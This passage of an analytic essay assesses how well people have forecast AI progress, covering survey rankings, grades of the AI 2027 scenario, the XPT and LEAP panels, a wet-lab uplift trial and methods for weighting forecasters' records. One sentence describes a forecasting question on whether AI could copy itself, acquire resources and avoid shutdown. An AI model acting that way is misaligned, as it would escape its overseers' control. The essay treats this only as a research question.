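Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who works on AI, found that his readers' 90% intervals for questions about AI were too narrow to be jointly right. One can detect this kind of overconfidence before anybody knows the answers. If ten people give 90% intervals and no single value lies inside more than six of them, at least four people will be wrong whatever the answer is. Because this is true whether AI progress is fast or slow, the check separates overconfidence from bad luck.

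### How known forecasters ranked

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three people at the organisation, which published the AI 2027 scenario, also took part. Among 413 forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was at a disadvantage because he had answered before o3, and he came 8th among the 138 people who did the same. Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, kept his own rank private.

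People known for expecting fast progress did well. Their lead over the other respondents was largest on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than the median forecast. A general tendency to predict fast change would have helped them on Cybench but not on public concern.

Their worst errors were also overestimates, as one would predict for people who expect fast progress. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. Because the three work together, they are closer to one forecaster than to three. Their ranks show that their shared outlook did well in 2025, but are only weak evidence about each person's judgment.

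### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario includes many numbers and dates, so readers can compare its predicted pace with actual progress. If an event that the scenario places 12 months after publication takes 16 months, progress is running at 75% of the predicted pace.

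In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* graded the group's own predictions and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI had reached that valuation by October.

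OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The forecast also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap turned out to be two months at most. That error concerned the structure of the industry, and expecting faster or slower progress would not have prevented it.

The grade for AI 2027's forecast of METR's time horizon depends on what counts as the prediction. The forecast came from a model, but the graph shared in April 2025 contained an error and showed a steeper path than the model's central one. Progress has run at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path and 0.66 times the pace of the published graph. The model was therefore about right, but a strict grader would score the graph, because that is what readers saw at the time.

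The method of averaging matters almost as much. The authors averaged the predictions within each category and then across categories, which gave about 65%. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about the pace of AI than measures of what it can do. That reason is sensible, and choosing the method that made the scenario look worse helps their credibility.

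In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues revised the estimate to 70–90%, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. Their biggest remaining error was on public attention to AI, which showed no sign of increasing in the poll they chose. Kokotajlo and Larsen had beaten most of the AI Digest respondents on a similar question, so they can forecast public opinion better than a crowd and still overestimate it.

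The authors also count much of their section on mid-2026 as a miss. They expected the Chinese government to bring the country's AI projects together and make computing power a national priority, and they see no sign that it has. Their estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was more accurate, since they put the measured gap at around four months.

Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although its scenario ran a quarter too fast, according to a figure he takes from its authors. The ranking is easier to defend because 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI to arrive, not their median. Their distribution had a long tail of late dates, which put the median after 2027, so they thought AI would probably progress more slowly than in their scenario.

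The scenario had a "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027, but Lifland's own median was 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked better than December 2028, the date from his team's earlier model. Three months later he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, during 2027. If they are right, the scenario was slightly too fast and Lifland's 2030 forecast was much too slow.

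METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress caused that reversal. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given under a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. METR's figure is partly a guess, so the error may be smaller than it looks. But people with a reputation for overestimating the pace of progress underestimated it here, which suggests that their stated ranges were too narrow.

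The group's members pushed their dates later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues brought them forward because AI agents had improved at programming faster than expected. People who only wanted AI to arrive soon would have been less willing to push their dates later. But the revisions have taken the group back to 2027, so a reader who had ignored all of them would now have about the same forecast as the group.

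### Two older predictions

Kokotajlo's reputation began with an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT, and it described how AI might develop from 2022 to 2026. For each year he asked what the obvious next step would be, which led him to expect AI systems that write notes to themselves before they answer and groups of AI agents that check each other's work.

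In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 through 2024. The reader judged 19 of the 35 predictions completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share that were completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The reader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Every wrong prediction had a difficulty rating of at least 3.

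Kokotajlo erred in both directions. Some events came earlier than he expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while he had expected this in mid-2024. AI first beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022, while he had expected this in 2025.

Collier (2026) discusses other misses with the forecaster in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but says the number is already in the billions. He overestimated other changes, expecting much more AI propaganda, separate internets for rival political camps, and enough new chip factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024.

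Someone who had simply expected fast progress everywhere would have made the second kind of mistake and few of the first. Kokotajlo also forecast pauses in some places. He wrote that AI models in 2024 would not be substantially bigger than those of the year before. The outside reader listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions. Collier counted it as a miss because some companies trained bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

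Such disagreements are common when people grade stories and essays. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* assesses an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It grades one claim on a broad reading but concedes that a narrow reading, that the very best models stay proprietary, was still true. The outside grading of Kokotajlo has a similar weakness, since the reader took about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who later co-wrote AI 2027.

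A larger problem is that people started paying attention to the 2021 scenario because it had come true. Suppose 200 people had written such scenarios and each had a 1% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, and people would now be paying attention to that scenario. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

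The AI Digest survey is a fairer test, because he was already known for the scenario when he entered. He placed 8th among the 138 early respondents, in the top 6%. We would expect this result from a skilled forecaster whose most famous success also involved some luck.

The other early record is a disagreement between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2021, Christiano settled on an 8% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky settled on at least 16%. Christiano set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, including how much credibility each should gain from the result.

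If two people give an event probabilities *p* and *q* and it happens, the evidence in favour of the first person is:

Credit in bits = log₂(*p* / *q*)

Yudkowsky would gain one bit if AI won gold, because his 16% is twice Christiano's 8%. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit would turn even odds about who has the better judgment into two to one. Getting to 20 to one would take 4.3 bits, or more than four wins of this size on unrelated questions.

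AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. But both he and Yudkowsky had thought it unlikely, and Yudkowsky's Brier score of 0.71 is much worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a forecast of 50%. Christiano had warned that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two had looked for a better question about their deeper disagreements over AI but hadn't found one.

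A commenter under the post forecast 30%, which beat them both and scored almost another full bit over Yudkowsky. When someone asked for the reasoning, the commenter had only an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought.

### Why collected predictions look too optimistic

Reviews of public predictions have reached almost the opposite conclusion from Todd's. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor collected 12 forecasts about 2025 and judged that nine had overestimated AI, one (her own) had underestimated it, and one was partly right. The only forecast she judged fully correct came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that no AI system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

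Some predictions of fast progress were badly wrong. One commentator predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would improve and replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%.

Others were months too early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one, so his forecast was wrong but much closer than the median AI researcher's forecast of 2054.

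Taylor herself identifies the main reason for her result, which is that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will be impressive. Suppose forecasts of a benchmark score follow a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 points, and the result is 50%. Three quarters of the forecasts are too low. But if only the people who expect more than 60%, about one in 11, think their view is striking enough to post, every forecast posted online will be too high.

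So Taylor and Todd can both be right. Todd relied largely on panels and surveys, where the organisers ask everyone the same question and record the unremarkable answers too. His review also covers most of 2026, when several forecasts that had failed in 2025 came true or nearly did. Neither collection can show which individuals have skill. People with extreme views are more likely to appear in Taylor's, and successful scenarios become famous because people single them out after the results are known.

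A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by publishing a list of predictions on a fixed schedule and grading all of them. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has done this since 2018. By its own grading in *Predictions*, 33 of 69 predictions came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The team deliberately chooses unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so getting nearly half right could reflect insight. But the predictions have no stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate how many the team should have got right.

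### Climate technology as a control

If experts forecast AI better because they understand it, experts on other technologies should have a similar advantage in their own fields. The XPT allows a small test of this, because its superforecasters and domain experts forecast climate technology as well as AI. The table compares their median forecasts for 2024 with the results reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

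| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic on the two non-AI questions, and the experts were further off on both. The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on the four AI outcomes, but their forecasts were closer there because progress exceeded expectations.

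We would see this pattern if specialists were enthusiastic about their own field but had no special knowledge of how fast it would move. The AI forecasts fit that explanation surprisingly well. Adding 1.2 to the superforecasters' log-odds on each of the four outcomes gives 25% for MATH (the experts said 21%), 20% for MMLU (25%), 46% for QuALITY (44%) and 7% for the olympiad (9%). The two groups largely agreed about which results were less likely, and differed mainly in how much progress they expected overall.

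The climate experts were different people from the AI experts, so their errors don't prove that the AI experts were lucky. Hydrogen and carbon capture are also a small sample, and both depend on building expensive plants, while a laboratory can raise a benchmark score with a new model. A better check would be whether the participants who expected the most from AI also expected the most from these two technologies. If they did, general optimism about technology would explain much of their success in forecasting AI.

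The AI experts may still have had good reasons to expect faster progress. The overall pace of progress could be the most important thing specialists know that outsiders don't. But only a period of slower progress would show whether the same people could predict that too.

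## Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over to real-world effects and distant dates

Most scored AI forecasts were about benchmark results a few months to three years ahead. The arguments that matter most to governments are about jobs, weapons, the economy and human survival, often decades from now. To trust a good benchmark forecaster on those subjects, we have to assume that the skill carries over to real-world effects, and to forecasts fifty years ahead rather than one. We have more evidence on the first assumption, because some real-world forecasts have already come due and no forecast for 2100 has.

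### Revenue, use and public concern

The AI Digest survey asked the same people about benchmarks and wider effects. They did well on most of the benchmarks, but their median forecast for AI company revenue was about half the actual figure, and their forecast for public concern was more than three times the actual figure. The survey measured concern as the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The table adds forecasts from LEAP and AI 2027.

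| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (LEAP superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (AI 2027) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| US work hours assisted by AI, 2025 (LEAP experts) | 4% | 5.7% |
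| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 2% | 0.625% |

The AI Digest respondents were also overconfident on these questions. Their 80% intervals contained the revenue figure 57.7% of the time and the public concern figure 73% of the time. The combined rate was 65%, compared with 81% for the benchmarks. Two outcomes are too few to establish that people are generally overconfident about real-world effects.

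Epoch AI found only partial explanations for the low revenue forecast. Some people may have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, but of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, only two clearly did so. The outdated starting figure also lowered their forecasts, but tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, gives $19.2 billion, which is still more than a third too low.

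Cotra, who came third in the survey, expected only about $17 billion in revenue. Her review on Planned Obsolescence says she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of what people usually say about AI forecasts. Her median forecast for the three companies in December 2026 was then $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly reached that median, not counting xAI. One person's record isn't enough to show whether accuracy carries over, and a better test would check whether the respondents who did best on benchmarks also did best on revenue.

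Even AI 2027, which overestimated the pace of progress on most measures, underestimated it on this one. Todd, however, thinks his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

LEAP asked what share of US work hours a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study, would count as assisted by generative AI. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market question copied from LEAP's, gives the experts' forecasts as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Use reached 5.7% about a year earlier than those forecasts implied. Since the panel began work in June 2025, the experts mostly misjudged how much people were already using AI, rather than the future. Murphy and colleagues also report forecasts for 2030 that can't be scored yet, including that AI will use 7% of US electricity and provide daily companionship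 for 15% of adults.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd, who agreed with them, finds none. This was an easy question, since someone who thought AI was useless would have given the same answer. The two leading companies' revenue of $100 billion is also only about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, so revenue could be double the forecast without visibly changing GDP.

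Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less accurately than benchmarks partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. This explanation fits the forecasts of public concern, where many respondents seem to have picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, and a few went above 5% because they expected job losses to alarm people. It fits the revenue forecasts less well, because the companies' past growth was known, though imperfectly.

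### Biological risk on tests and in the laboratory

OpenAI rates its models for several kinds of danger, and respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast whether those ratings would rise during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time.

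The low forecast for weapons came partly from how respondents read the criteria. A model would reach the "high" level if it helped an expert invent a new kind of threat, or if it gave meaningful help to someone with basic training in a relevant field. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted the second, but GPT-5.2 appears to have met it. OpenAI rated its own model, so the rating is weaker evidence of danger than a measured effect would be.

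Specialists made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most thought it would take until after 2030 for AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. But this was another test score, and it didn't show that AI could help an amateur grow a virus.

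The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial to find that out. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would complete all three tasks.

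| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the group with AI was five times too high. The results correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But the 95% interval for the AI group is about 2% to 13%, which is below even the superforecasters' forecast of 16%.

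The two biology studies are the best evidence that forecasting test scores and forecasting real-world effects are separate problems. People with relevant expertise underestimated AI's performance on an exam but overestimated its effect in a laboratory. A forecaster who responded to the exam result by raising every forecast about AI would have been less accurate about the laboratory trial.

The superforecasters did best on this question, which is unusual for one about AI. They kept their lead in more than three quarters of simulated resamples, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more than subject knowledge for predicting trials, but warn that one noisy result can't prove it. The superforecasters may also have benefited from expecting less of AI in general, just as enthusiasts benefited from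 expecting more of it on benchmarks.

The virologists mainly overestimated how well beginners would do without AI, perhaps because the techniques have become routine for virologists. Their error had little to do with AI itself. Their median forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' implied that AI would double it. After seeing the results, the respondents expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial would show whether these forecasts are too low.

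### The XPT's test of long-range views

Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked against outcomes for decades. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants who were most accurate on near-term questions did not cluster around either figure, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 scored questions and their estimates of various risks for 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. It concludes that short-range accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-range views are most credible.

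The near-zero correlation makes a strong link between XPT scores and views on risk unlikely. With 169 people, chance alone would produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. But a score on 38 questions is a rough measure of skill, so the correlation could be near zero even if skill and views on risk are related.

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) found in simulations that such scores didn't reliably reveal differences in long-run accuracy, even over 100 questions. We can see why in a simple case where every event has a true probability of 50%. Ada knows this, always says 50%, and scores exactly 0.25. Ben says 40% or 60% at random, so he scores 0.16 or 0.36 on each question, with an expected average of 0.26. Ben will still beat Ada 31% of the time over 38 questions, and 14% of the time over 100.

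Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. The institute's summary gives no figure for it. If reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as 0.15, small enough that random variation could obscure it.

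Other tournaments have separated good forecasters from bad ones with fewer questions. The Good Judgment Project needed only about 15 answers from each person, but it was comparing the best and worst of a large group of volunteers. The XPT's participants were already a select group, and when people differ less in skill, luck accounts for more of the variation in their scores. The 38 questions also covered subjects far from AI, such as renewable energy, and there is little reason to expect someone's forecast of hydrogen prices to show whether they are right about AI and extinction.

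So neither side can cite the XPT's best forecasters in support of its view. But the result doesn't show that the two sides are equally credible, or that a longer record on AI questions would be uninformative.

The 15 people who best forecast the laboratory trial gave a median chance of 0.18% that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all 77 participants. The ranges overlapped heavily. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters and none were virologists, so the small difference may reflect their backgrounds rather than their accuracy.

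In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the XPT participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a result is less likely to embarrass them. The worried participants could answer that they fear systems that don't exist yet, so they have no reason to make extreme forecasts for the next few years. The data fit both explanations.

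### Predicting other people's forecasts

If an outcome is decades away, organisers can score forecasters on something that can be checked soon. In 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed using reciprocal scoring for existential risks, a method Karger and others had described the year before. Organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can score these predictions within days, even when the forecasts are about pandemics 25 years from now.

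The teams must not be able to coordinate, or they could agree on a number. If they can't, and each expects the other to think carefully, a team's best strategy is to work out the right answer, since the other team will be trying to do the same. Karger and colleagues call this a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as it proves useful against real outcomes. It does prove useful in the short run, because people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to predict events well.

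In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That may be a sign of poor judgment, but it may also be because people often assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would tend to overestimate others' forecasts, whether or not their own was right.

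A second study, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), found almost no link between participants' accuracy and their own views. It surveyed experts about computers that might have experiences of their own, and scored them on two questions about what their peers would say. The better predictors tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, but no correlation was significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made.

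Reciprocal scoring also depends on the group being roughly right. Someone who perfectly predicted LEAP's median forecast for FrontierMath would have received the top score, even though that forecast was badly wrong. Nobody can yet measure how wrong the group's forecasts for 2100 are.

### Near-term questions that might change minds

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would make people with opposing views agree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks doing this in spring 2023. A question counted as a "crux" if its answer would change someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

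The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but they barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited growing government and public attention after the release of GPT-4, not anything the sceptics had told them.

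To measure a crux, the researchers asked how likely the event was and what each person would believe if it happened or didn't. Suppose a worried participant gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happened, she would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it didn't, she would raise it to 29.7%. Her average future estimate is still 25%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

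An answer can therefore change her estimate a lot, but she can't expect the change to go in a particular direction. If she did, she should change her estimate now.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

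Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes. These are the subjects on which forecasters have track records, so existing records are of limited use for settling the argument. Both groups already thought that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by these figures puts the chance of catastrophe, if such AI arrives, at roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group, so almost all of their disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes that powerful.

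The method also depends on people knowing how they would react, and the biology studies give some reason to doubt that they do. In the first study, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI did match them, but when Parry and colleagues then surveyed a different group, the median for a similar event was still 0.3%. Because the groups differed, this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update, but it suggests that people may not react as strongly as they predict. AI forecasters may not be an easy substitute either. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones.

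Most of the cruxes have a deadline in 2030, and nobody seems to have published results for any that came due earlier.

### How much a short record can prove

People who favor short-range records argue that nothing else can be checked. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can be calibrated on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which happens at most once. They propose frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, to learn which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight on longer questions. When a forecaster has no record, it is harder to tell whether a persuasive long-range argument is correct. But Sarma and colleagues accept that extending the method to distant dates is an unsolved problem. Experts consulted for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) had already ranked how to validate forecasts as the most important question on their research agenda.

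The opposing argument is that long-range claims depend on premises that short-range questions don't test, so even a perfect record of forecasting FrontierMath scores would be little evidence that someone is right about those premises. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their two groups disagreed about whether AI systems would commonly develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about method. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

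Accuracy also falls as forecasts extend further into the future. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites an analysis that found this pattern in Metaculus forecasts, and argues that success at forecasting elections is no reason to trust forecasts of extinction. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years. Specialists' 25-year forecasts have beaten simple base rates on some political questions, but were much less accurate than their short-term forecasts.

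The critics are right that short-term questions don't test most of the premises behind long-term forecasts, but they do test one of them, the pace of AI progress. The worried group's median answer for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who has underestimated AI year after year should be less confident in the later date. But that record is very little evidence about whether an AI with that much power would be dangerous.

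### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the tournament. Question 51 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Under the formula Christiano used for his bet with Yudkowsky, the experts would gain 3.2 bits of credit from a yes, while the superforecasters would gain only 0.12 from a no. Bostrom's opinion alone could therefore seriously damage the superforecasters' record but do little damage to the experts'.

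Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of US GDP from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are in the labor force. The economic questions will test whether people who forecast benchmarks well in 2022 also foresaw the wider effects. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether accuracy over two or three years is related to accuracy over five to eight, and whether people who do well over the longer period have different views of extinction risk.

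Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions will resolve in the same year. Forecasting Research Institute researchers say that even if one side turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030, it will still be unclear how far to trust that side's forecasts for 2100.

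## How to weigh competing claims about AI's future

Before the 2030 results arrive, governments, companies and ordinary readers have to decide which forecasts to act on. Forecasters' track records can guide that choice, but only if we can say how much more trust a better record deserves.

### From a record to a weight

Suppose Ada and Ben have both published probabilities, and we want to know whose view of the world to rely on. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief after new evidence, gives:

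P(Ada's view is right, given the result) = P(result, if Ada's view is right) × P(Ada's view is right) / P(result)

If Ada's view is right, the result had exactly the probability she gave it. Writing the same equation for Ben and dividing one by the other removes P(result), which leaves:

New odds = old odds × (Ada's probability for the result / Ben's probability for the result)

After several unrelated results, we multiply by one ratio for each result. The logarithm of the product of these ratios is the difference between Ada's and Ben's total log scores, so a lead in log score converts directly into odds.

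The XPT, in which superforecasters and experts answered the same questions in 2022, gives four ratios for AI.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, we would multiply the ratios and get odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. If all four reflected a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, we should count it once. We would then use the typical ratio (the fourth root of the product), which gives odds of only 2.8 to 1.

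The correct odds lie between those for four independent outcomes and those for a single outcome, because the outcomes shared a cause but weren't identical. For example, a model can read long passages well and still fail at olympiad proofs. By the formula for correlated forecasters, four outcomes are worth 2.1 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.4 at a correlation of 0.6. Raising 2.8 to those powers gives odds of about 9 to 1 and 4.4 to 1, though these are only a rough guide.

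There are good reasons to stay near the bottom of that range. For the three benchmarks, the percentages presumably measure the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, but the rule requires the probability of the actual score itself. With the first measure, someone who was certain that AI would score 100% would look perfect. If both groups' distributions were bell-shaped and equally wide, the benchmark ratios would fall to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, the product to 21, and the typical ratio to 2.1.

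A low weight is also easier to undo. If progress slowed next year and the results favored the superforecasters by 2.8 to 1, someone who had favored the experts by 2.8 to 1 would return to even odds, which seems right after one surprise in each direction. Someone who had favored the experts by 65 to 1 would still favor them by 23 to 1.

The choice of figure matters most to people who began with a strong opinion. A reader impressed by the Good Judgment Project might have trusted superforecasters over experts by 3 to 1. The lower figure would lead that reader to trust the two groups about equally, and the higher one to favor the experts by about 22 to 1.

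The choice of weights often matters less for an actual forecast. The XPT's experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Weighting the groups equally gives 5%, weighting them 2.8 to 1 in the experts' favor gives 6.9%, and weighting them 65 to 1 gives 8.9%.

These odds compare groups and are much less informative about individuals. Murphy and colleagues find that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. We can't assume that the experts' odds of 2.8 to 1 apply to a single professor's prediction.

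The odds also measure only relative accuracy. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but they still did not forecast well. If we treat the four outcomes as independent, a forecaster who had given each one 50% would beat the experts by 31 to 1.

### Shrinking a short record

A forecaster with five excellent results has probably been both skilled and lucky, and the luck won't last. The usual remedy is to move the person's score part of the way towards the average of similar forecasters, which statisticians call shrinkage:

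Expected future score = average + *r* × (own score − average)

Here *r* is the reliability of the record. It depends on the number of questions *n*, on the correlation *ρ* between a person's luck on one question and on another, and on *k*, the variance of luck on a single question divided by the variance of skill between people:

*r* = 1 / (1 + *k* × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*))

Suppose *k* is 20, the average Brier score is 0.20, and Ada's is 0.10.

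| Questions answered | *r*, if *ρ* = 0 | Ada's expected score | *r*, if *ρ* = 0.3 | Ada's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.10 | 0.190 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.13 | 0.187 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.117 | 0.14 | 0.186 |

A long record on unrelated questions eventually shows whether a forecaster is skilled. When the questions all depend on the pace of AI progress, the evidence barely improves after the first 20, and a hundred of them provide less evidence than five unrelated ones. Someone judging a forecaster's skill should therefore look for results from another year, or from a part of AI where progress was slow, before counting more benchmarks from the same year.

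The value of *k* here is only an illustration, and a real one would have to be estimated from many forecasters' scores on AI questions. The average should also come from a comparable group. An estimate for an unknown machine learning researcher, for example, should start from the average record of machine learning researchers rather than that of all forecasters.

### Correcting a known lean

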